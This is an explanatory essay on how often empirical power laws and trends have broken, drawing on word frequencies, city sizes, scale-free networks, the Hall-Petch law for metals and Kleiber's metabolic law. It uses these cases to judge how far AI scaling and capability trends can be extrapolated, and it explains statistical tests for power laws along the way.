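# How often empirical power laws across science have broken, and what that implies for AI forecasting

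## What counts as a power law, and what counts as a break

Forecasts in engineering, economics and artificial intelligence often start from data that have followed a straight line on a logarithmic scale for years. Someone, such as an engineer planning a factory or a government writing rules for future AI systems, then has to decide how far to extend the line. The line alone is not enough to decide this, but the record of similar lines can help. There are many of these, in word counts, metals, animal metabolism, transistors, disk drives and solar panels. Some have held over the whole range anyone has checked. Others bent, stopped, or turned out on closer inspection never to have been very straight.

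Using that record takes some care with words, because people apply "scaling law" to quite different objects and "broken" to quite different events.

### The definition

A power law is a relation of the form y = a·x^b, where a and b are constants. Multiplying x by a given factor multiplies y by a fixed factor, whatever the starting value of x. The exponent b matters far more than a, because a mostly reflects the choice of units.

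Under a long-standing but disputed rule in biology, an animal's metabolic rate, the energy it burns per day, is proportional to its body mass raised to the power 3/4. The fourth root of 16 is 2, and 2 cubed is 8, so an animal 16 times as heavy as another burns 8 times as much energy, or half as much per kilogram. Under the rule, every 16-fold increase in mass brings the same 8-fold increase in energy, whether the increase is from a mouse to a rat or from a dog to a horse.

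Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + b·log x, so a power law is a straight line with slope b when both axes are logarithmic.

This is also why people are tempted to extrapolate power laws. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, contrasts human heights with the sizes of American towns. The tallest person on record stood 272 cm and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8, and most people are close to a typical height. The largest American city has at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest town, and there is no clear typical size. Nothing in a power-law formula indicates a scale at which the law should stop holding. If the law does stop holding somewhere, we have to learn where from physics, economics, or data outside the range of values over which people have so far observed it.

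### Three things called scaling laws

Some scaling laws describe a distribution of sizes. In *Moby Dick*, a few words appear constantly and most rarely, and Newman's plot of how many words occur at least a given number of times is close to straight on logarithmic axes. City populations behave similarly. Altmann (2024), in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, recounts how the physicist Felix Auerbach noticed in the early twentieth century that the population of Germany's r-th largest city was roughly that of the largest divided by r. Dresden, ranked sixth, should therefore have had a sixth of Berlin's population, and the actual ratio was 1 to 6.22.

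Other scaling laws relate two quantities measured on the same object, such as an animal's mass and its metabolic rate, or the size of the crystal grains in a metal and the metal's strength. Altmann's example is the economic output of American cities, which grows roughly as population to the power 1.12, so a city twice as large has about 2.17 times the output. Newman leaves such relations out of his review, along with Newton's law of gravity, because they are not distributions. A distribution is hardest to check in its tail, where there are few items to count and no one can produce more. A relation between two quantities is often easier to test, since an experimenter can make a finer-grained metal and measure its strength.

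Several famous relations add a constant to a power law. A metal's strength is usually written as a constant plus a power law in grain size, and a language model's error as a floor plus a power law in computing effort. Because of the constant, the raw data form a curve on logarithmic axes even when the law holds, so this curve should not be counted as a break.

Moore's law, in its common form, is an exponential trend over time in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Each added year multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so the trend is a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. It is not a power law, because a power law links multiplication of x to multiplication of y, and multiplying a calendar date by two is meaningless. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, classifies Moore's law and Kryder's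 law (the equivalent for disk storage) as exponential growth. It treats the experience curve, a power law between a product's unit cost and the total number made so far, as a separate family. S-curves are another family in the review, and they matter for forecasting because the early part of an S-curve can look just like an exponential.

### How a power law becomes an exponential trend

The experience curve goes back to a 1936 study of aircraft by Wright, and often bears his name. Each doubling of cumulative production cuts unit cost by a constant percentage. Now suppose that cumulative production x itself grows exponentially, at rate r. Then:

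cost = a·x^(−b), with x = x₀·e^(rt)

cost = a·x₀^(−b)·e^(−b·r·t)

So cost falls exponentially with time, at a rate equal to the size of the exponent times the growth rate of the input. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, credit Sahal with pointing this out in 1979.

Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 20 per cent, and cumulative production doubles every three years. Cost then falls by about 7 per cent a year, which is a straight line when cost is plotted on a log scale against date. If demand weakens and the next doubling takes six years, cost falls by less than 4 per cent a year. The trend over time has broken, but the power law still holds because each doubling still cuts cost by 20 per cent.

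The trend over time can also hold while the experience curve breaks. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Magee and others on technologies whose costs kept falling exponentially even though experience, measured by yearly patent output, did not grow exponentially. In most histories, nobody can tell which of the two relationships is more fundamental. Lafond and colleagues tested both on 51 products and technologies and found that they forecast about equally well, largely because cumulative production had grown so smoothly. Their forecasts diverge only when growth in the input speeds up or slows down, which is when a forecaster most needs to know which one to trust.

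### What counts as a break

A break is a lasting departure from the fitted law, whether an acceleration or a slowdown, that is larger than the past scatter around the law can explain.

"Larger than its past scatter explains" is less innocent than it sounds, because the answer depends on how one thinks the scatter arises. If points bounce around a fixed and known line, a forecast ten years out should miss by about as much as a forecast one year out. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model technology costs differently, as a random walk with drift: each year's shock stays in the series and the next one adds to it. In the simplest version of that model, with m yearly changes to estimate the trend from and a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

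K²·(τ + τ²/m),

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term is the accumulation of future shocks, and the second comes from having estimated the slope on limited data. With five yearly changes and a ten-year forecast the bracket comes to 30, so the typical miss is about five and a half times the yearly shock. A miss of four times K would look like a clear break to someone who believed in a fixed line. To Farmer and Lafond it would be an ordinary decade. Their model did well when they tested it on the past records of 53 technologies, which is a reason to be slow in declaring cost trends broken.

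What happened to a claimed law can then go under one of five verdicts.

1. It held over the tested range. New measurements, outside the data used for the original fit, still lie on the line. This covers only the range people have tested, and a law that nobody has pushed very far has had little opportunity to fail.
2. It never fitted well. Better statistics or more data show that the line was a poor description from the start.
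3. It ended at a limit of range. The line was good up to some point, and then something stopped it. A metal's grains, for instance, cannot be smaller than its atoms.
4. It changed slope. A different straight line took over, steeper or shallower.
5. It survived only because people redefined the measure. The original quantity left the line, a substitute stayed on it, and the name moved to the substitute.

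One possible verdict is that a law was never there, because Altmann deliberately leaves truth out of his definition of a statistical law. He requires only that somebody has proposed the function for many settings, that it is simple, and that it plays a part in some theory. Researchers who applied stricter tests have disputed several well-known cases, including the claim that many kinds of networks have power-law distributions of connections.

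Some cases are hard to classify, and word frequencies are one example. In a single book, they follow a fairly straight line. In the whole of English Wikipedia, or in millions of scanned books, the common words still follow that line, but the frequencies of rare words drop faster, and Altmann reports that two power laws joined together describe the data best. This looks like a change of slope, but Altmann is inclined to read it as support for the law, because the same joined curve, with the same parameters, fits very different English collections. Both readings are scientifically defensible. But a forecaster has to count the bend as a break, because anyone who had extended the line from one book to a million would have got the rare words wrong.

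### Why the verdicts change the answer

In an invented sample of ten proposed power laws, four held, two never fitted well, one ended at a limit, two changed slope and one held only after being redefined. The share that broke depends on which of these outcomes count as breaks, and on whether the two that never fitted well count as power laws.

The share of laws that broke in these ten histories ranges from 25 to 60 per cent, depending on which laws and which kinds of failure are counted. If only a change of slope counts, and the two laws that never fitted are left out because they had nothing to break, the share is two in eight. Adding the law that hit a limit makes it three in eight, and adding the redefined law as well makes it four in eight. If all ten claimed laws are included and the two that never fitted count as failures, it is six in ten.

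None of these figures is the single correct one, but one usually suits a given decision better than the others. Someone who has just seen a straight line in a new paper should count the laws that never fitted, since the new one could easily be another. If the line has already passed careful tests, those cases are mostly irrelevant. Whether to count a redefined law as broken depends on what the person needs. A buyer whose plans depend on the price of a transistor isn't helped by Moore's law still holding in some other unit.

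### The lines under AI forecasts

AI forecasts rely on lines like these mainly because theory does not yet offer much else. The three most important are loss against compute, loss against date, and ability against date.

Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of unseen text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and its error on that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69 and one quarter gives 1.39, so a lower number means a better prediction. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these errors over all the words in a test set.

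Of the three, only the relation between loss and training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a real power law. According to Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, loss within a family of model designs falls predictably as a power law in compute, in the amount of data and in model size. They write that "we still do not know" why it does so or what sets the exponent.

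Loss against date is a trend over time, and until recently outsiders could see little of it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and argued that developers should use loss as a common measure for safety standards. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with Anthropic's curve in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. As Kaplan describes the OpenAI proposal, laboratories would agree on limits based partly on loss, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Under such a scheme, extending the trend would forecast when developers would reach each limit.

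As with the experience curve, if compute grows exponentially and the power law holds, the part of the loss above its floor should shrink by a fixed percentage a year, so the absolute falls should get smaller. OpenAI's loss has instead fallen faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight segments to OpenAI's record and finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. If this acceleration lasts, it is a break in the trend over time. The chart doesn't show whether the power law in compute also changed, because it plots loss against dates. Raschka would "love to see the same plot" against training compute. Faster growth in compute could steepen the line without changing the power law. Better training data or methods could also steepen it, by shifting a model family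 onto a new curve.

Most people care about ability against date, which is the hardest of the three to measure because someone has to construct the scale. The research group Epoch AI combines results on many tests into one index. The top score on this index has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. Another measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, reports that the evaluation group METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled every 7 months, and that models released in 2025 suggested a doubling about every 3.5 months.

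Those look like the same break observed twice, but Epoch AI found no acceleration in an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted that index best. The result also depends on whether one plots each company separately or only the industry's best model. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist split Epoch's main index by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's seems to have done the same only in late 2025, though the data are sparse and noisy. On that reading, each company sped up once, but because the leading company changed in between, a chart of the industry's best model could make it look as if the whole field had sped up twice.

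## Testing whether a claimed power law was ever there

Before asking whether a power law will break, a forecaster has to ask whether the data ever followed one. For a long time, researchers judged this by plotting the data on logarithmic axes and, if the points looked straight enough, fitting a line and reporting its slope. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, trace this method to Pareto's work on wealth at the end of the nineteenth century. They think nobody should trust it, and the stricter procedure they proposed has changed the conclusions about many famous power laws.

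### Why straightness proves little

Clauset and colleagues drew 100 random numbers from each of three distributions: a power law, an exponential and a log-normal. In an exponential distribution, large values become rare very quickly. A log-normal is the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve, and it tends to arise when many random factors multiply together. All three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes. A true power law has to look straight on such a plot, but many other distributions can too, especially in small samples.

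The fitted slope is unreliable too. In another test they generated 10,000 numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, so the density of values of size x falls as x^(−2.5). They then estimated the exponent by least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total of squared misses. A line through an ordinary histogram gave 1.39, with a reported error of 0.05. Fitting the share of values above each size worked much better for continuous data, but for whole numbers it gave 2.57, with a reported error of 0.006. This estimate is off by more than ten times the reported error, and nothing in the output would have revealed that.

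Least squares is unreliable here because its error formula assumes independent, bell-shaped scatter around the line. The logarithm of a count doesn't scatter that way, especially in the tail, where a bin may hold one item or none. In the plot of the share of items above each size, every point includes all the items beyond it, so neighbouring points share errors and the fit looks more certain than it is. A high r², the share of variance the line accounts for, is weak evidence for a power law, because a log-normal can also produce a high r² over many orders of magnitude.

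These complaints are about distributions. Regression is the normal tool for a relation between two measured quantities, such as grain size and strength in a metal. Published neural scaling laws have had fitting errors too, though.

### The procedure

Few real data sets follow a power law down to their smallest values, so the first step is to find the cutoff, x_min, above which the law might hold. A cutoff that is too low includes values that don't follow the law, which distorts the estimated exponent, while one that is too high discards usable data. Clauset and colleagues try each candidate cutoff, fit a power law to the data above it, and measure the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted law. They keep the cutoff with the smallest gap. In their tests, this method worked well with about 1,000 or more observations above the cutoff.

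Next comes the exponent. They use maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed data most probable. For continuous data this gives

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ / x_min),

where n is the number of observations at or above the cutoff and the sum runs over all of them. The standard error is roughly (α − 1)/√n.

If five invented towns have 10, 12, 15, 20 and 80 thousand people and the cutoff is 10 thousand, the ratios to the cutoff are 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 8. Their natural logarithms are 0, 0.18, 0.41, 0.69 and 2.08, which add up to 3.36. So α = 1 + 5/3.36 = 2.49, with a standard error of 1.49/√5, or 0.67. The largest town supplies about 60 per cent of the sum, so an estimate from a small sample depends heavily on whether the sample includes a big town. With 500 towns and the same average logarithm, the standard error would shrink to 0.07. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least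 50 observations as a rule of thumb.

The formula returns an exponent for any data, even data that don't follow a power law, such as people's heights, so the third step tests the fit. The test generates a thousand or more synthetic data sets from the fitted law, fits each one afresh, and measures the gap between each set and its own fit in the same way. The p-value is the share of synthetic sets with a bigger gap than the real data. A small p-value means that a true power law would rarely produce so poor a fit by chance, and the test rejects the law when p is 0.1 or less.

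Passing this test does not prove that the data follow a power law, because another curve may fit just as well. The last step is therefore to fit other distributions to the same data and compare how probable the data are under each of them and under the power law. The alternatives include the log-normal, the exponential, the stretched exponential (which has a heavier tail than the exponential) and a power law with an exponential cutoff, which follows a power law up to some scale and then falls faster. If the difference in probability between two distributions could be due to chance, the data do not favor either one.

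### Twenty-four claimed power laws

Clauset and colleagues ran the procedure on 24 data sets previously claimed to follow power laws. Seventeen passed the goodness-of-fit test and seven failed. The evidence for power laws looks weaker when this result is combined with the comparison against rival distributions.

| Power law passed the test? | Rivals | Number | Data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None plausible, in the judgement of Clauset and colleagues | 1 | Word frequencies in *Moby Dick* |
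| Yes | Others also plausible | 10 | Bird sightings, blackouts, book sales, cities, religions, wars, citations, papers per mathematician, protein interactions, terrorist attacks |
| Yes | Version with a cutoff fits better | 6 | Solar flares, surnames (weakly), Internet links, phone calls, email address books, species per genus |
| No | Version with a cutoff fits better | 4 | Forest fires, earthquakes, web hits, web links |
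| No | No support for a power law | 3 | Web download sizes, personal wealth, a bacterium's metabolic network |

So in ten cases the line bends down at the far end, which is where a forecaster would be extending it.

The log-normal was even harder to rule out. They could exclude it for only one data set, the web downloads, where the power law had also failed. Even for *Moby Dick*, where they call the power law "truly convincing", the comparison slightly favored it over the log-normal, but with a p-value of 0.69, which is inconclusive by their own rule, so "truly convincing" may be a bit generous.

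When two curves both fit, which one is right often doesn't matter within the range of the data. Clauset and colleagues note that network engineers planning capacity may only need to know that the tail is heavy, meaning that very large values are much more common than under a bell curve or an exponential. But they warn in a footnote that curves nobody can tell apart within the data can differ enormously far out in the tail, for instance in the predicted frequency of major earthquakes.

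On logarithmic axes a log-normal is a parabola, and a wide one bends so slowly that a short stretch of it can look straight. Suppose the natural logarithm of some quantity has a standard deviation of 3, and the data span two orders of magnitude. A straight line tangent to the log-normal in the middle of that range is only about 34 per cent too high at the edges, which passes for a good fit when the data are noisy. Three orders of magnitude beyond the data, the line predicts about 110 times as many values of that size as the log-normal does.

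### Words: half the books pass

Most early tests of Zipf's law for word frequencies used fewer than a dozen texts. In *Large-scale analysis of Zipf's law in English texts*, Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2015) used 31,075 texts from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They set no cutoff, so the law had to fit every word, including those that occur once, with the exponent as the only adjustable number.

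"Zipf's law" covers several formulas that agree for common words and differ for rare ones, so they tested three. One, an exact power law for the number of words that occur at least n times, fitted about 40 per cent of the texts. Another, an exact power law for the number that occur exactly n times, fitted 15 per cent. The third, due to Mandelbrot, fitted almost none. Their counts imply that 52 per cent of the texts fitted at least one of the first two. If every text had followed one of these formulas, about 95 per cent would have passed the test for that formula.

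I read this as a good result for such a simple rule, though far from a universal law. The "exactly n" version did slightly better than the "at least n" version in texts under about 13,000 words, but it fitted almost no texts over 100,000 words, while the "at least n" version still fitted many over 200,000.

Pooling books produces the bend at rare words that Altmann describes. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2013) places the bend between about the 10,000th and the 100,000th most common word in a pool of some 4,600 texts, and notes that the single texts it analysed were too short to reach that range. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) finds that frequency falls slightly faster among the rarest words even within single works such as *David Copperfield*, but the difference is easy to overlook.

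Zipf's law fits the common words much better. *From Boltzmann to Zipf through Shannon and Jaynes* (2019) pools more than 40,000 English books, two billion words in all, and drops Roman numerals, anything containing characters other than the 26 letters, and every word that occurs fewer than 10,000 times. The remaining words follow Zipf's law. They are only about half a per cent of the distinct words, but they make up 93 per cent of the running text. A forecaster with one book could therefore have predicted most of the text in a library while being wrong about nearly all of its distinct words.

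### Cities: which part of the curve?

For cities, "Zipf's law" usually means the pattern Auerbach noticed in Germany, where a city's population was inversely proportional to its rank. The economists Gabaix, in 1999, and Eeckhout, in 2004, both started from Gibrat's law, the idea that a city's percentage growth does not depend on its size, but arrived at different distributions. If each city's population is multiplied by a random growth factor every year, city sizes tend towards a log-normal distribution. The same process can produce a power law if something keeps small cities from shrinking indefinitely, so a small change in the assumptions about small cities alters the predicted number of giant ones.

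Eeckhout reported that the sizes of all American places in the 2000 census follow a log-normal distribution. Levy objected in 2009 that the largest cities do not. Eeckhout replied that the top of the distribution lay well within the log-normal's margin of error, and that a researcher interested only in the tail could use either a log-normal or a power law. *Gibrat's law for cities* (2009) tries to settle the dispute with a more powerful test. It estimates an exponent of about 1.4 for roughly the 1,000 largest cities and rejects Zipf's value of exactly 1 at the 90 per cent level.

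Clauset and colleagues had fitted a power law to the same census. Their exponent of 2.37 refers to the density of cities at each size. Subtracting 1 converts it to the scale on which Zipf's value is 1 and gives 1.37, close to the other estimate. The fit covers only the 580 largest of 19,447 places, and their comparison of the power law with the log-normal came out almost exactly even.

Under exact Zipf, where the exponent is 1, the tenth-largest city has a tenth of the population of the largest. With an exponent of 1.4 it has about 19 per cent, nearly twice as much. Fitting villages and cities with a single curve requires a different formula, and *The Gompertz-Zipf city size distribution and urban allometry* (2026) proposes a double exponential. I think a power law describes the top few per cent of American cities tolerably well, but Zipf's version has the wrong exponent.

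### The fight over scale-free networks

In 1999 Barabási and Albert found that in three networks the number of links a node has, called its degree, followed a power law. They called such networks scale-free and explained them by preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. Within a few years researchers were reporting scale-free networks nearly everywhere.

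In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) tested 928 network data sets from biology, technology, transport and social life. They graded the evidence because "scale-free" had come to mean many things. A complicated network can yield several simple graphs, so a network qualified for any grade except the top one if at least half of its graphs met that grade's criteria.

| Grade | Requirement | Share of networks |
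|---|---|---|
| Strongest | Nearly all of the network's graphs meet the "strong" conditions | 4% |
| Strong | "Weak", plus an exponent between 2 and 3 and no rival that fits better | 10% |
| Weak | "Weakest", plus at least 50 nodes in the power-law part | 19% |
| Weakest | The power law passes the goodness-of-fit test | 29% |
| Super-weak | No rival fits better, even if the power law itself fits badly | 46% |
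| Not scale-free | Neither "weakest" nor "super-weak" | 49% |

The grades overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. Broido and Clauset also report that a log-normal fitted at least as well as a power law in 88 per cent of the networks. The log-normal fitted better in 48 per cent, and neither fitted better in 40 per cent. The power law fitted better in the remaining 12 per cent.

The sample included many networks that there was little reason to expect to be scale-free. More than a quarter were growth patterns of fungi and slime moulds, and none of these met even the "weakest" standard. Leaving them out raises the share of networks that met "weakest" from 29 to 40 per cent, but the share that met "strongest" only from 4 to 5 per cent. Results varied more by field, with 28 per cent of technological networks reaching "strong" compared with no social networks.

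Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, attacked the definition while Broido and Clauset's paper was still a preprint. They argue that expecting a pure power law from real data is like expecting Newton's laws to give tidy results in a world with friction. Their definition allows the power law to be multiplied by any "slowly varying" function, such as a logarithm. Doubling the degree changes such a function by a proportion that shrinks towards zero as the degree grows, so only the far end of the distribution has to approach a straight line on a log-log plot. By this definition, and with a limit on the exponent that they admit is arbitrary, 49 per cent of 35 undirected networks had power-law degree distributions. Of 49 directed networks, 24 per cent had power-law distributions for both incoming and outgoing links, and 82 per cent had one for at least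 one of the two.

They acknowledge that no finite sample can show whether a network meets this definition. One of their examples is a growth model in which attachment is slightly stronger than proportional to degree. The model has no power-law tail in the long run, yet its degree distribution looks like a clean power law until the network has about 10¹⁷ nodes. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) instead takes random subsamples of each network and checks whether the departures from a power law change with size as they would in a truly scale-free network. Many of the networks it examined pass.

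Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, thinks the two camps are talking about different objects. One studies an ideal network that grows forever by the same rules, and the other studies the finite network in the data. For example, in an infinite scale-free network with an exponent below 3, an epidemic can always reach a large share of the population, but this well-known theorem does not hold for finite networks. Holme would keep both ideas and give them separate names. He also reports that most of his colleagues had already stopped caring, since for most purposes a heavy tail matters more than its exact formula.

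For forecasting, I side with Broido and Clauset. A forecaster needs to know what happens over the next order of magnitude, and a definition that allows any shape over any finite range doesn't constrain that. If "power law" means a line that someone could safely extend, most of these networks should be classed as cases where the law never fitted well.

### Do strict tests reject everything?

A serious objection to these tests is that no real process follows a simple formula exactly, so a large enough sample will expose the difference, however small. Altmann writes that large databases "invariably" make departures from statistical laws significant. On this view, a test of whether the law is exactly true mostly measures sample size.

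The 24 data sets give some support to the idea that small samples pass more easily. The median number of observations above the cutoff was 239 for the 17 that passed and 6,794 for the seven that failed. Nine of the 17 passes had fewer observations there than any of the failures, and the data set on religions passed with only 39. The phone call data are the big exception, passing with about 100,000. So a pass on a small sample means little, and a failure on a huge one may reflect a misfit too small to affect any decision. It is more useful to know how large the misfit is, and whether it grows towards the end of the data from which the forecast will extrapolate.

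The tests also assume that observations are independent, and can wrongly reject a true power law when they are not. In *Testing statistical laws in complex systems*, Gerlach and Altmann (2019) built an artificial process whose values follow a power law by construction but each depend on the one before. With 100,000 values, the standard test rejected the true law almost every time. Values had to be 407 steps apart to be effectively independent, so the sample was equivalent to only about 245 independent observations. When Gerlach and Altmann shuffled the data and tested samples of that size, the false rejection rate fell to the expected 5 per cent.

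They then applied the correction to real data. The Gutenberg-Richter law describes how quickly earthquakes become rarer as their magnitude rises. The standard test rejected this law on 59,555 Californian earthquakes, but the corrected test did not. The outcome was uncertain for the words of Joyce's *Ulysses*, and both tests rejected a power law for the links between parts of the Internet.

The earthquake law was not rejected, but this is weaker evidence for it than it first appears. By Gerlach and Altmann's cautious estimate, earthquakes had to be 791 events apart to count as independent, which leaves about 75 independent observations. Clauset and colleagues found that with 100 or fewer observations, their test could not reject a power law even for data drawn from an exponential. Trends over time have a similar problem. If costs move as a random walk, as in Farmer and Lafond's model, each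 year's cost starts from the last one, so thirty yearly points close to a straight line are much weaker evidence for that line than thirty independent measurements would be.

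## Laws of size in materials and living things

For decades, researchers have tested two laws of size over ever wider ranges, one for the strength of metals and one for metabolism, and argued over why they hold. Gravity is a useful comparison because its law has so far passed every test at longer and shorter distances. All three laws have proposed physical explanations, so we can use them to check whether people who know why a power law holds also know where it will break down.

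### Why small grains make strong metals

An ordinary piece of metal is a mass of small crystals, called grains, whose rows of atoms point in different directions. Around 1950, Hall and Petch found that iron and steel get stronger as their grains get smaller, and other metals soon turned out to behave the same way. The usual formula is

strength = σ₀ + k/√d,

where d is the average grain diameter, σ₀ is the strength of a very coarse-grained piece, and k sets how much the grain boundaries add. Strength here means yield stress, the stress at which the metal starts to deform permanently.

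The standard explanation involves dislocations, which are lines in a crystal along which the rows of atoms don't match up. When a dislocation moves, one part of the crystal slips past another a row at a time, which takes far less force than sliding a whole plane of atoms at once. But a dislocation can't easily cross into the next grain, where the rows point another way, so dislocations collect at the boundary in what metallurgists call a pile-up.

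The square root comes from the length of the queue. The number of dislocations in it is proportional to the grain size d times the excess stress, which is the applied stress minus σ₀. Each dislocation pushes on those ahead, so the stress at the front is the excess stress times the number in the queue, and is therefore proportional to the excess stress squared times d. The next grain yields when the stress at the front reaches some fixed value, so the excess stress needed is proportional to 1/√d.

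Schiøtz, Di Tolla and Jacobsen (1998), in *Softening of nanocrystalline metals at very small grain sizes*, quote experiments in which copper with grains of about 40 nanometres yielded at about 400 megapascals (MPa). Extending the Hall-Petch line to 7 nanometres gave about 800 MPa. These rounded figures imply that σ₀ is about 112 MPa and k about 1,820, with d in nanometres. Copper with 100-nanometre grains should then yield at 112 + 1,820/10 = 294 MPa. Cutting the grain size to a quarter, or 25 nanometres, doubles the part of the strength that comes from the boundaries, so the copper should yield at 112 + 1,820/5 = 476 MPa.

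For grains of 1 nanometre the formula gives about 1,930 MPa, although such a grain would contain only about 45 atoms.

### Where the line turns down

The pile-up argument itself implies that it fails for small enough grains. The number of dislocations in the queue is proportional to stress times grain size d, so if the stress needed grows as 1/√d, the number shrinks as √d. A grain a quarter of the size holds half as many, and a small enough grain can't hold a queue at all. As grains shrink, a growing share of the atoms also sits in the boundaries.

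Schiøtz and colleagues simulated a cube of copper 10.6 nanometres wide, made up of 8 to 64 grains averaging 3.3 to 6.6 nanometres across. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the atoms lay in grain boundaries. They stretched the cube by up to 10 per cent while calculating the forces between atoms, using seven arrangements for each grain size. The copper got weaker as its grains shrank. Most of the deformation came from small slips at the boundaries, each involving a few atoms, and dislocations crossing the grains contributed little.

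These samples were too small to show where the normal behaviour reverses. Schiøtz and Jacobsen, in *A Maximum in the Strength of Nanocrystalline Copper*, found the turning point with systems of up to 100 million atoms and grains of 5 to 50 nanometres. Strength peaked at a grain size of 10 to 15 nanometres. With larger grains, the copper deformed mainly through the movement of dislocations, and with smaller ones, the grain boundaries slid.

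The simulated copper deformed very fast, at a rate that would stretch it by 10 per cent in a fifth of a nanosecond. In *Atomic-scale modeling of plastic deformation of nanocrystalline copper*, Schiøtz (2004) reports that a tenfold slower rate lowered the stresses by about 15 per cent without changing the trend. He also saw true pile-ups in grains of about 50 nanometres, and notes that another group's simulations of aluminium put the turning point at about 18 nanometres.

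Laboratory evidence took longer to sort out. Experimenters had reported softening as early as 1989, but according to *Simulations of mechanics and structure of nanomaterials*, many of the early measurements probably came from samples with unnoticed pores. Denser copper showed no softening down to grain sizes of about 10 to 15 nanometres. The first reports of a break were therefore probably wrong about those samples, although there was a break at slightly smaller sizes. As late as 1999, Schiøtz, Vegge and colleagues wrote in *Atomic-scale simulations of nanocrystalline metals* that it was unclear whether the experiments showed a real effect or just poor samples.

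Lu, Chen and colleagues, in *Revealing the Maximum Strength in Nanotwinned Copper*, later found a peak in strength in the laboratory. Their copper contained thin layers whose crystal structures mirror each other, and it was strongest when the layers were 15 nanometres thick. This supports the simulations but does not exactly reproduce them, because mirror boundaries differ from ordinary grain boundaries. The review *The Hall–Petch and inverse Hall–Petch relations and the hardness of nanocrystalline metals* finds evidence that the mechanism changes below 30 nanometres. *A cylindrical sintering method for more realistic grain boundaries* (2026) puts the change below about 20 nanometres and the softening at around 10.

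A well-informed metallurgist in the 1990s could have predicted that the line would end somewhere in the tens of nanometres or below, but little more. Metallurgists were already discussing how pile-ups are suppressed in very small grains in 1991. In 1997 Hahn and Padmanabhan published a formula for boundary sliding in which strength peaks at a grain size of 4√6, or about 9.8, times the width of a grain boundary. *Implications of an analysis of the shear transformation of a zone* (2026) finds that an effective width of about 1 nanometre suits the formula, which puts the peak at about 10 nanometres. However, an effective width is not an independent measurement, and the same paper suggests testing the formula on materials whose boundary width is already known.

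### Was it ever a square root?

The exponent is in dispute even for ordinary grain sizes. In *The Hall-Petch effect as a manifestation of the general size effect*, Li, Bushby and Dunstan (2015) replotted the classic data on iron, steel, brass, copper and other metals against both 1/√d and 1/d. By eye, the two fits were about equally good.

They prefer 1/d, multiplied by a slowly changing logarithm, because it follows from a simpler mechanism. To multiply, a dislocation has to bend into an arc inside its grain. A smaller grain forces a tighter arc, and the stress needed is proportional to the curvature. Lawrence Bragg proposed this in 1942, before there was much data. Another problem with the pile-up theory is that many metals exceed the upper limit it sets on k. In practice, metallurgists fit k afresh to each set of data.

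The choice of formula hardly matters within the data. A 1/d curve that agrees with the square-root line for copper above at 1,000 and 100 nanometres differs from it by less than 8 per cent between those sizes. But at 10 nanometres, one order of magnitude beyond that range, the line gives about 690 MPa and the curve about 1,540. Li and colleagues accept that the Hall-Petch formula is fine for interpolation, where it does as well as a curve drawn by hand, but call relying on it "a very dangerous approach to extrapolation".

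Their statistical case for 1/d is much weaker than they make it sound. The curvature theory implies a minimum strength for each grain size, and nearly all of their 55 data sets lie above it. They count each one as doubling the odds in favour of their theory. Allowing for overlap between data sets still leaves about 45 doublings, or odds of more than 30 trillion to one. This assumes that if the theory were false, a data set would be equally likely to fall above or below the minimum. But a square-root law would also put most coarse-grained metals above it. For copper with 10-micrometre grains, the minimum is about 33 MPa and the square-root line gives 130 MPa. There is also some direct evidence for the square root. In 1970, Aldrich and Armstrong measured silver over a wide range of grain sizes, compared three exponents and found that 1/√d fitted best.

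The choice of exponent also affects where the law breaks. Data for very fine-grained iron, aluminium and titanium start to fall below the 1/d curve at a grain size of about 3,000 atomic spacings, which for iron is nearly a micrometre. Under the 1/d law, the break therefore comes at grains some 60 times larger than those at which simulated copper begins to soften.

### Kleiber's line

Biologists could explain why large animals burn less energy per kilogram long before they had good data. According to *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling*, Sarrus and Rameaux proposed in 1839 that metabolism depends on heat loss, which occurs through an animal's surface. If every length doubles, the surface grows fourfold and the volume eightfold, so surface is proportional to volume to the power 2/3. Rubner checked the idea on dogs in 1883.

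In the early 1930s Max Kleiber found a steeper slope, close to 3/4. He had 13 measurements, according to Painter's *Data from necropsy studies and in vitro tissue studies* (2005). *Coevolution of body size and metabolic rate in vertebrates* says that 3/4 began as a rounded figure that made slide-rule calculations easier, and that biologists only later started to treat it as a law of nature.

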